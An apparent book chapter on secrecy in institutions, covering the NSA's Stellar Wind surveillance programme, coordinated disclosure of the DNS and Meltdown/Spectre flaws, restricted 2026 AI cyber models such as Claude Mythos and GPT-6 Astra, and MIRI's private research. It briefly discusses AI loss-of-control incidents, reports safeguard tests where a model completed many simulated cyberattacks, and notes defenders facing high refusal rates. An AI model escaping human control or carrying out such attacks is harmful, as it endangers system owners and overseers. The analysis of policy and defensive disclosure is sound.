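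*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response team could help with the first kind. The paper recommends preparing for the second kind by investing now in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack.

An AI team would also be harder to staff than NEST, which recruits from government-owned laboratories. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and might have to investigate their own employer or a rival. The team would also need quick access to privately owned data centres, some of them abroad. Duncan's question about who commands at the bomb would then involve companies and foreign governments, which would have to know about the team well before it asked for access.

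## The NSA's secret surveillance programme after 2001

By September 2001 NEST was an old institution, and Congress and the public knew roughly what it did. After the attacks of that month, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and now also helps judge AI models, started a new surveillance programme. The White House hid the programme from most of the people whose job was to oversee it. Officials called it the President's Surveillance Program and gave it the cover name Stellar Wind.

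Outsiders know how the programme worked largely because of inspectors general, who audit government agencies from within. In 2008 Congress ordered five of them, from the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), to review it. They delivered a classified report in July 2009 and published a separate unclassified summary (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). A partly declassified version of the full report came out in April 2015, and a fuller one followed after The New York Times sued (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Further-Declassified Version*).

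### What the NSA collected

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government generally needed an order from a special court to wiretap, within the United States, a call that began or ended there. After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. General Michael Hayden, its director, said it could not under existing law. He thought the court was too slow. An emergency rule allowed 72 hours of surveillance before a court order, but the attorney general first had to make sure the case would satisfy the judges.

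The government could have asked Congress to change the law. The House intelligence committee had already begun drafting an amendment, and on 20 September the NSA's top lawyer asked the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, what he thought of it. The inspectors general found no reply from him. Instead, Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted an order that let the NSA act without the court, and President George W. Bush signed it on 4 October. Hayden recalled that neither the Justice Department nor the NSA's lawyers had helped write it.

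Under the order, the NSA collected the content of international calls and emails when it had probable cause to believe that one of the parties was involved in international terrorism. The wording also covered calls entirely within the United States. Hayden did not realise this until Addington mentioned it, and he told Addington that the NSA would not collect those calls.

The NSA also gathered metadata in bulk. For a phone call, this meant the two numbers and the call's date, time and length, but not its content. Analysts used it for "contact chaining". They started with a suspect's number, listed every number in contact with it, and then every number in contact with those. If each number has 100 contacts, the first step finds 100 numbers and the second up to 10,000. A third step could reach a million, and analysts decided that going beyond two was not useful. The NSA wanted everyone's records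 because nobody could know in advance which numbers would be connected to a suspect. In 2006 it estimated that its analysts would see about one in every four million of the phone records it held.

### The few who knew

Hayden needed White House approval to tell members of Congress, judges or his own inspector general about the programme. Until May 2003 only three people at the Justice Department knew about it: Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, who handled applications to the surveillance court; and John Yoo, a lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Yoo's direct supervisor and Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, never got access, although Ashcroft had asked the White House to include Thompson. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2009) counted six officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense who had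 access.

Brenner recalls in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* that he became the NSA's inspector general in April 2002 and learned of the programme four months later. By then it had run for ten months without involving him or his predecessor. Hayden thought it inappropriate to involve an inspector general while nobody knew how long the programme would last.

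The NSA had a good reason to keep its targets and methods secret. Al-Qaeda's members, like the German navy with Enigma, could have changed how they communicated if they had known what the NSA could intercept. But this was a poor reason to hide the programme's legal basis from a deputy attorney general, who already handled some of the government's most sensitive secrets.

The order had to be renewed every 30 to 60 days, which Justice Department officials described as a way to keep checking the programme's value. Each time, the CIA wrote a memorandum on the terrorist threat. The agency's chief of staff then added a paragraph, which had originally come from Gonzales or Addington, recommending that the surveillance continue. When the CIA's acting general counsel thought that a draft did not make a compelling case, he asked for more threat information or a revision. The memoranda did not routinely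 assess whether the programme had helped against earlier threats. Because the review started with the recommendation and then looked for support, it was unlikely to stop the programme. Bush signed 43 authorisations, and no CIA director ever withheld his signature from a memorandum.

### One lawyer's opinions

Yoo wrote his first legal opinion on the programme itself on 2 November 2001, four weeks after Bush signed the order and Ashcroft certified it as lawful. Yoo noted that the opinion had not gone through his office's usual editing and review because the subject was so sensitive and time was short.

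According to its text, FISA was the only lawful way to conduct this kind of surveillance. Yoo argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power as commander-in-chief. In his view, FISA offered a "safe harbor", a procedure the president could use but did not have to. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but Yoo considered these searches reasonable because national security outweighed the privacy of the people affected.

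When Yoo left in May 2003, the White House chose Patrick Philbin to advise on the programme. He soon noticed that Yoo had left out a section of FISA that lets the government conduct surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. Yoo had assumed that FISA did not expressly apply to wartime, but Congress had written this section specifically for it. Philbin pressed the White House to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, to the programme, which it did in November. Goldsmith shared his concerns, and the two later found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe everything the NSA was collecting.

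The Justice Department's inspector general called the department's reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". This is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that secrecy made a team's work worse. The missing section was in a published statute, and another specialist could have pointed it out in an ordinary review, but for almost two years no other specialist in Yoo's office was allowed to see what he had written.

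The flaws in Yoo's reasoning did not prove that the whole programme was illegal. Philbin at first thought Yoo's conclusions were probably right, and he and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme while they worked on a new legal opinion. That opinion, finished in May 2004, relied on Congress's authorisation of military force after the attacks. It supported the programme as it stood after Bush had changed it.

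### The dispute of March 2004

In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington that they had serious doubts about the programme. According to Goldsmith, the White House officials promised to stop it if the Justice Department found that it had no legal support. But they bristled when he asked them to let James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, into the programme, and did not agree until late January.

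On 4 March 2004 Comey explained the problems to Ashcroft over lunch, and Ashcroft agreed with him. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill and went into hospital. Comey took over Ashcroft's powers a week before the current order was due to expire and refused to certify a renewal unless the programme changed. Comey recalled Cheney warning him that refusing would risk "thousands" of lives.

On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room with the renewal in an envelope. Comey heard they were coming and got there first. He confirmed the visit in Senate testimony, which Salon's *The hospital room showdown* (2007) reprinted in part. He testified that Ashcroft stated his objections strongly, then said they didn't matter because Comey was now the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left. FBI Director Robert Mueller, who arrived moments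 later, described Ashcroft in his notes as "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed".

Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith, Mueller and several others considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter by hand. On 12 March Bush spoke to Comey alone. Comey came away believing nobody had fully told Bush about the Justice Department's concerns, although the president's staff had known of them for weeks. Bush then told Mueller to work with Comey on a solution, and signed two changes to the programme over the next three weeks.

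The officials did correct part of it, but only because they were ready to give up their jobs. Brenner makes a similar point about his own post in a chapter heading, which says that an inspector general is not independent "if you can't afford to quit". The officials' threat to resign also worked because they were senior. Reporters would have asked why the head of the FBI and much of the Justice Department's leadership had resigned in an election year, while a junior analyst's resignation would have gone unnoticed.

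### Congress, the court and the inspectors general

The United States relies mainly on legislators, judges and inspectors general to oversee secret work. The White House told a few of each about the programme, but in ways that limited what they could do.

US law lets the president restrict notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber of Congress, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Critics pointed out that the NSA's programme was not covert action, because it only collected intelligence, partly inside the United States. At first Hayden briefed only the four committee leaders. By January 2007 he and his successor had given 49 briefings to legislators and their staff, and Hayden said that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the programme.

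It was hard for legislators to give informed consent to the programme. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney by hand that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without talking to his staff or a lawyer. On the afternoon before the hospital visit, Cheney and others told all eight leaders about the dispute with the Justice Department but did not invite anyone from the department. Gonzales said the consensus was to continue, but some of the Democrats present later disputed this.

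The surveillance court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the programme in January 2002. Ashcroft emphasised that he was not asking the court to approve it. At the White House, Lamberth's successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, could read a letter from Yoo on the programme's legal basis, but she could not keep a copy. Until January 2006, she was the only judge on the court who knew of the programme. She worried that information from it would end up in ordinary warrant applications, so she told the Justice Department to remove it. Baker then had to ask his lawyers to change their applications without telling them why. Some were unwilling to sign, so their cases went to other lawyers.

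The court was a much stronger check once the government needed its approval. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly allowed the bulk collection of internet metadata, but limited who could search the database and why. The court began overseeing the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the judges that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. The court then forbade the NSA to search the records without its approval for each number, except in an emergency. It let the collection continue because the government insisted that the records were vital.

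Brenner and his successors at the NSA carried out three investigations and ten reviews. They found mistakes, such as typing errors that put the wrong numbers under surveillance, but no deliberate misuse. This is meaningful evidence in the agency's favour, but the reviews checked whether staff followed the president's orders, and the biggest dispute was whether those orders were lawful.

### Whistleblowers and the press

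An employee who thinks a classified programme is illegal can report it inside the agency, and since 1998 a law has let intelligence staff take an "urgent concern" to Congress through their inspector general. Reporting can work when the overseers do not know about a problem, but it works less well when they have already accepted it or have no access to the programme.

Thomas Tamm worked in the Justice Department office where Baker was asking lawyers to change applications without explanation. The White House had not given Tamm access to the programme, but he could tell that something was unusual, and in 2004 he called The New York Times from a pay phone. The newspaper held its story for a year at the White House's request and published it on 16 December 2005. The next day, Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting international calls, but he did not mention the bulk records. According to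 the inspectors general, this article and an expected one in USA Today were the main reasons the government sought the court's approval for the phone records in 2006.

The public still didn't know about that approval. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was false, but he could not say so without revealing classified information.

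Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that required a phone company to hand over its customers' call records every day. Snowden said he had raised concerns inside the agency, which the NSA disputed. Any internal complaint about the collection of phone records would have gone to officials, judges and legislators who had already approved or tolerated it. But Snowden also took many documents on foreign spying that were unrelated to Americans' phone records, so his case supports publishing this one order more strongly than it supports leaking in general. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

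Brenner thinks agencies must keep limiting operational secrets to people who need them, but that the government must publicly set the rules for what it may collect. Under such a system, Americans could have debated in 2001 whether the NSA should hold everyone's phone records, without al-Qaeda learning which numbers the agency was watching. An enemy would still learn something from the rules, but this would do much less harm than publishing the targets.

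### Whether the surveillance worked

The FBI had the best data on how useful the NSA's tips were. It counted a tip as significant if it led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist or the recruitment of an informant. In a sample of tips from 2001 to 2005, 1.2 per cent were significant. A second study examined all the tips of one kind that the NSA had sent since August 2004 and found no significant ones.

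Mueller said he "would not dismiss the potency of a program based on the percentage of hits". A single tip that stopped a major attack could justify thousands that led nowhere. But the tips that led nowhere still took up agents' time, and the FBI generally kept what it had learned about the people it investigated, even when it found no link to terrorism. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's work. Officials at different agencies tended to cite the same few successes.

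Secrecy was part of the reason the programme was not more effective. The CIA had given access to a disproportionate number of senior managers and too few of the analysts who might have used the information. FBI agents complained that tips arrived without enough detail or guidance on what to do with them. Newspapers emphasised the effects of secrecy when the full report came out, and Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015) quoted the Times as saying that secrecy had "hampered its effectiveness". Secrecy may also have harmed people on trial. No terrorism prosecutor knew about the programme until mid-2004, so prosecutors could not check whether the NSA held evidence that a defendant had a right to see. The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that the department consider re-examining past cases.

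After Snowden's leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, studied the phone records separately. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

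Three of the five members also concluded that the collection was illegal. The law allowed the government to demand records relevant to an investigation. Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014) quotes their objection that the government was in effect treating "essentially all telephone records" as relevant. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the majority had taken too narrow a view of the programme's value.

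Hayden made the strongest claim for the programme, telling the Senate in 2006 that if it had existed before September 2001, the NSA would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers, Khalid Almihdhar and Nawaf Alhazmi. The board rejected this argument as it applied to phone records. The NSA had already intercepted Almihdhar's calls to a house in Yemen, and the government could have asked phone companies about that one number without collecting everyone's records. Intelligence officials also said the programme had helped show that there were fewer terrorist cells in the United States than they had feared, which is useful information that a count of foiled plots would miss. But the NSA could have gained much of the same reassurance from targeted searches, and neither review found a clear success that depended on bulk collection.

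### What the 2015 reform kept

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the collection that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask the surveillance court for permission to obtain those within two steps of a suspect's number, so its analysts could still do contact chaining. The act also provided for outside lawyers to advise the court in important cases. Such advice would have been useful when Yoo was the only lawyer explaining the programme to the court. The act also required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, or at least a summary.

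The NSA stopped using the new phone system in 2019 after it had received records it was not entitled to, and Congress let that power expire in 2020. By then, intercepting the content of calls and emails had a firmer legal basis than under Bush's secret orders. In 2007 a surveillance court judge refused to let NSA officials choose foreign targets without a judge's approval for each one, and Congress responded by changing the law to allow it. The inspectors general noted that the new laws gave the government broader surveillance powers than the secret programme had. The 2015 act left most of the power to intercept content in place.

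## Secret repairs of software flaws, from DNS in 2008 to restricted AI models in 2026

Software engineers who keep a flaw secret usually decide in advance when to reveal it, whereas the NSA's surveillance programme had no planned end. In a process called coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who can repair it. They agree on a date, and the details are published once users can install a fix, or patch.

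### A flaw in the internet's directory

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as mit.edu into the numeric address of a computer. When someone types a name into a browser, their internet provider's name server asks other servers for the address and stores the answer for a while. Nearly everything on the internet relies on those answers. An attacker who plants a false answer can send a bank's customers to a copy of its website, or read email meant for someone else.

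Attackers had planted false DNS answers since at least 1989, but engineers had added defences that left very few chances to do so. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around those defences while looking for a faster way to deliver video. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that his test attacks worked in as little as ten seconds. The fault was in the design of DNS, so all the major makers of DNS software had to act.

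Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose nonprofit maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in 20 seconds and told him never to repeat it over a mobile phone. According to Santa Clara Magazine, 16 experts and vendors met on 31 March at a Microsoft office in Redmond, near Seattle. Some had come from as far away as Finland, and many did not know why they were there. Sophos, a security company, credits US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, with helping to bring the companies together.

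The group settled on a stopgap. A forged answer had to contain the right random number, and the patch made that number much harder to guess, so an attacker who had needed tens of thousands of attempts would now need billions. Attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so the group chose a fix that hid the flaw. Every vendor released it on the same day, 8 July. Securosis (2008), a research firm, called this strange because nobody could work back directly from the fix to the vulnerability. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days and planned to explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

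### The leak of 21 July

The experts had kept the secret for more than three months. Once the patch was public, it lasted another 13 days.

Kaminsky's request annoyed other researchers. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote on Twitter that he doubted there was "any meat" to the announcement, and Dino Dai Zovi noticed that the timing suited Kaminsky's talk well. Administrators complained that they had to weigh the risk of patching against a danger that nobody would describe. Changing DNS can disrupt a whole organisation, and this patch did not work properly with some firewalls. In an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *Kaminsky on the net-shaking DNS bug* (2008), Kaminsky recalled people telling him they could not get the resources to patch without knowing what the bug was.

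Kaminsky won over Ptacek and Dai Zovi in a private conference call. Halvar Flake, a German researcher, thought silence was the greater danger and published a guess at the flaw after reading a few basic sources, including the German Wikipedia. A full description then appeared on a Matasano website. Ptacek called it an accident, but he had written the text in advance to publish alongside Kaminsky's talk, according to a Wired passage that a reader posted under Boing Boing's *How Dan Kaminsky broke and fixed DNS* (2008). The description came down quickly, but copies had already spread. Within days, a public toolkit for testing defences included working attacks. Soon afterwards, someone took over some of AT&T's servers and showed people a fake Google page full of advertisements.

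By 6 August internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers, and 70 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had patched their systems. But between 30 and 40 per cent of name servers were still vulnerable. Because of the leak, the slowest organisations had 16 fewer days to prepare, and some of them had been slow because they did not know what the patch was for.

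Even so, the secrecy helped. Attackers used the flaw almost as soon as they learned of it, but by then a fix had been available for nearly two weeks. If the description had appeared in March, there would have been no fix to install. The repair also depended on luck, because Kaminsky knew the right people and wanted the flaw fixed. Nobody was in charge of the internet's security, so nobody could have overruled him if his plan had been bad.

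### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 the industry used the same method on an even larger problem and drew far more criticism. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in computer processors that could let a malicious program read sensitive data from memory. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Google, universities and other companies discovered them independently.

Google's security team, Project Zero, told Intel about the processor flaws in June 2017. It normally gives a company 90 days before it publishes, but after consulting the companies it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018. Intel (2018) told a House committee by letter that a core group of companies developed fixes, and that Intel then informed certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, on condition that they keep quiet until that date. Outsiders meanwhile noticed that operating system makers were preparing patches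 for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The companies moved publication forward to 3 January. The repair work had revealed the secret, much as missing papers had led Flerov to infer a secret project in 1942.

Intel had not told US-CERT, which learned of the flaws from the news on 3 January. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for security flaws, also learned of them from the news that day, although Intel's letter cited a CERT guide to coordinated disclosure among the standards it had followed. Smaller companies outside the chosen group also had to wait for the announcement, so they began work when attackers could already read about the flaws.

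The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the heads of Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to ask who had proposed the embargo and why. According to AppleInsider, the committee observed that a handful of companies, mostly large ones, had the embargoed information. The committee also asked whether anyone had studied the embargo's effect on hospitals, energy companies and technology firms that relied on the affected products.

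Intel replied that there was no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, that industrial control systems were probably at low risk, and that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any faster. The last point is partly reasonable, since a hospital cannot rewrite the software of an Intel chip. But users also have to install fixes, and they need advice on which machines matter most. US-CERT helped spread such advice in 2008. Intel's answer about infrastructure also covered only industrial controllers, not the ordinary computers in hospitals, although the committee had named healthcare in its question.

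Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the news leaked early and it never briefed them in advance. Early leaks do the most harm to those due to be told last, who in this case included the officials who would have to warn everyone else. The leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees later wrote to CERT/CC about the episode. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, they were concerned that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security.

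### How many people to tell

Each person who joins a secret repair may improve it, but may also leak the secret. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking before the deadline, the chance that none of n participants leaks is 0.99^n. That is about 85 per cent for 16 people, as at Redmond, 37 per cent for 100, and 13 per cent for 200.

These figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent, but they show why organisers keep the list short. Organisers should add a participant if the harm it can prevent by preparing early exceeds 1 per cent of the harm that a leak would do to everyone. A company that writes software for a billion users easily meets this test, but a single hospital usually does not, even if it has more to lose from an attack than the software company. The rule may protect the most people overall, but it lets the organisers, who tend to be large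 vendors, decide which other people go unprotected for longer.

The length of a secret repair matters as well as the number of people involved. People have more chances to leak in seven months than in three, and other researchers have more time to find the same flaw independently, as several did with Meltdown and Spectre. A deadline limits both risks, gives a slow company a reason to hurry, and lets outsiders know when they can judge the work.

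### Anthropic's Mythos models

In 2026 AI companies began to restrict models that could find flaws in almost any software. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

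Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as possible before other people had similar tools.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it estimated that, for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cited a Financial Times report that the new partners included Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, warned that adding partners would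 make access harder to control and increase the damage if the controls failed.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

- Defense Access is for organisations that protect their own systems, and for some independent researchers. It covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins.
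- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individual researchers cannot apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic tested the arrangement by asking its Claude Opus 5.5 model to carry out ten multistage cyber operations, five times each, under different safeguards. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That is about the same success rate as with no safeguards, so in this test, preventing misuse of Red Team Access depended almost entirely on Anthropic choosing trustworthy users and monitoring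 them.

The public now has access to a version of the restricted model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the more widely released Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Mythos remains available only to vetted organisations.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon, but that a group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities first. Approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak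 Blue.

Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and people responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, possibly for good reason, since a list of people with an unrestricted hacking tool would interest anyone who wanted to steal access to it. But without the names, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the testers for the importance of their systems or for their value as customers. According to Fortune, the company saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

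In November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who carry out authorised attacks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, says the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

### Found and fixed

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. By October Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes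 that this total came from 33 survey reports by some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. It is the programme's hardest figure for an outsider to check. It also counts vulnerabilities that have been found but not necessarily repaired, and users remain exposed until the software is fixed.

Repairs to open-source software are easier to see because anyone can read the code. Volunteers maintain much of this software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, hired security firms to check many of the results, and reported flaws to the maintainers. By 22 May, according to Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled, from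 about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic had warned in May that finding flaws had become easier than the work that follows, in which human experts confirm each flaw and a maintainer writes and tests a fix. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count probably misses some repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them, and the newest reports were still inside the usual 90-day window. But 90 days may be too short for a volunteer with dozens of reports. The security firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings by November, and fewer than a third of those had reached the maintainers.

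In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about the lack of detail, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, and called it "a big problem" that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. Anthropic answered that publishing details before users had installed a fix would put them at risk. This is the usual reasoning behind coordinated disclosure. It is a good reason to withhold a description of a flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold totals or leave inconsistencies in them unexplained.

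Anthropic does offer one check on its secrecy. For each finding it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the full description. Nobody can practically recover the description from the hash, but changing a single letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. A matching hash does not prove that the finding was important, or even real. The dates are also less certain than the text, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

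About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, cross-checked the published records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 fixes on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed list. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude judged 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In 18 cases someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also noted that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity still considered such tools very valuable for finding flaws. He could make this comparison only because Anthropic had published part of its records, and nobody can do the same for the partners' 129,000.

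### Defenders without access

Every defender outside these programmes must use weaker tools or stronger ones that often refuse requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A model cannot easily distinguish people who want to fix a flaw from those who want to exploit it, because both need much of the same information. When Anthropic expanded its programme in June, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media that the rest of the industry was still "outside the club".

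According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported in November that some researchers with access to Daybreak Blue still felt its limits left them worse equipped than attackers. Attackers could use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and remove the safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to provide them safely on that scale. Its tiers and the Fable models are attempts to serve more people in the meantime. The company has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. For now, the companies that sell the models choose most of the defenders, and a small firm they turn away cannot appeal to anyone else.

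### A head start of several months

Restricting a model helps only while attackers lack an equivalent. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027). Those companies could release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in making its programme sound urgent, but events have not made the forecast look exaggerated. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although the two models are hard to compare because the companies' tests differ.

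A rival that also restricts its model does little harm to the plan, but an open-weight model of the same strength would defeat it, because nobody could recall the copies or make users keep the safeguards. Anthropic's forecast gives no separate date for open-weight models, but its lower figure of six months would leave too little time to patch much of the software. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 of the reported open-source flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing list. Attackers with a comparable model could find many of the same flaws themselves, even if nobody leaked them.

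The large partners are in a better position because they can assign paid staff to fix their own code. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. A restricted release may therefore most help the companies that were already best able to protect themselves, though everyone who uses their products also benefits.

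Faster repairs would help more than longer secrecy. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on having GPT-6 Cyber search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. TechCrunch reported that the project prepared patches for 948 potential flaws, or about $1,300 per flaw. CyberScoop reported that the flaws had already been patched. If companies can repair software at that price, a head start of a few months could help a great deal, provided that maintainers have time to check the patches and users install them.

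## MIRI's private research and the idea of a decisive act by a small group

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began to keep most of its research private. Its researchers worked on alignment, and they feared that some of their ideas might also help people build dangerous AI. Unlike engineers who hide a software flaw, they did not know what they were hiding or roughly when they would publish it.

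Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical questions, such as how a system can reason about a larger world that contains it.

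### The decision of 2018

In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, the institute announced that it would explore new research directions alongside its mathematical work. Most developers train AI models by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model's numbers to reduce its errors. The trained model may work well even though nobody understands how. MIRI wanted to find another foundation for AI, one that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas but did not expect it to compete with ordinary AI models.

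Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had puzzled over how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. Mathematicians had already worked out the concepts that explain this, so he could learn them. He thought nobody had yet done the same for alignment, and that researchers could not even state the problem precisely.

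MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that they would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular expected safety benefit. Whereas Gregory Breit's committee of physicists had held back only sensitive papers in 1940, MIRI held back nearly everything because it doubted that it could tell harmless results from sensitive ones in advance.

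Soares explained the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This method tracks rounding errors but does not speed up calculations, so a similar alignment idea would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. An advance in alignment might resemble either example, and researchers might need years to find out which.

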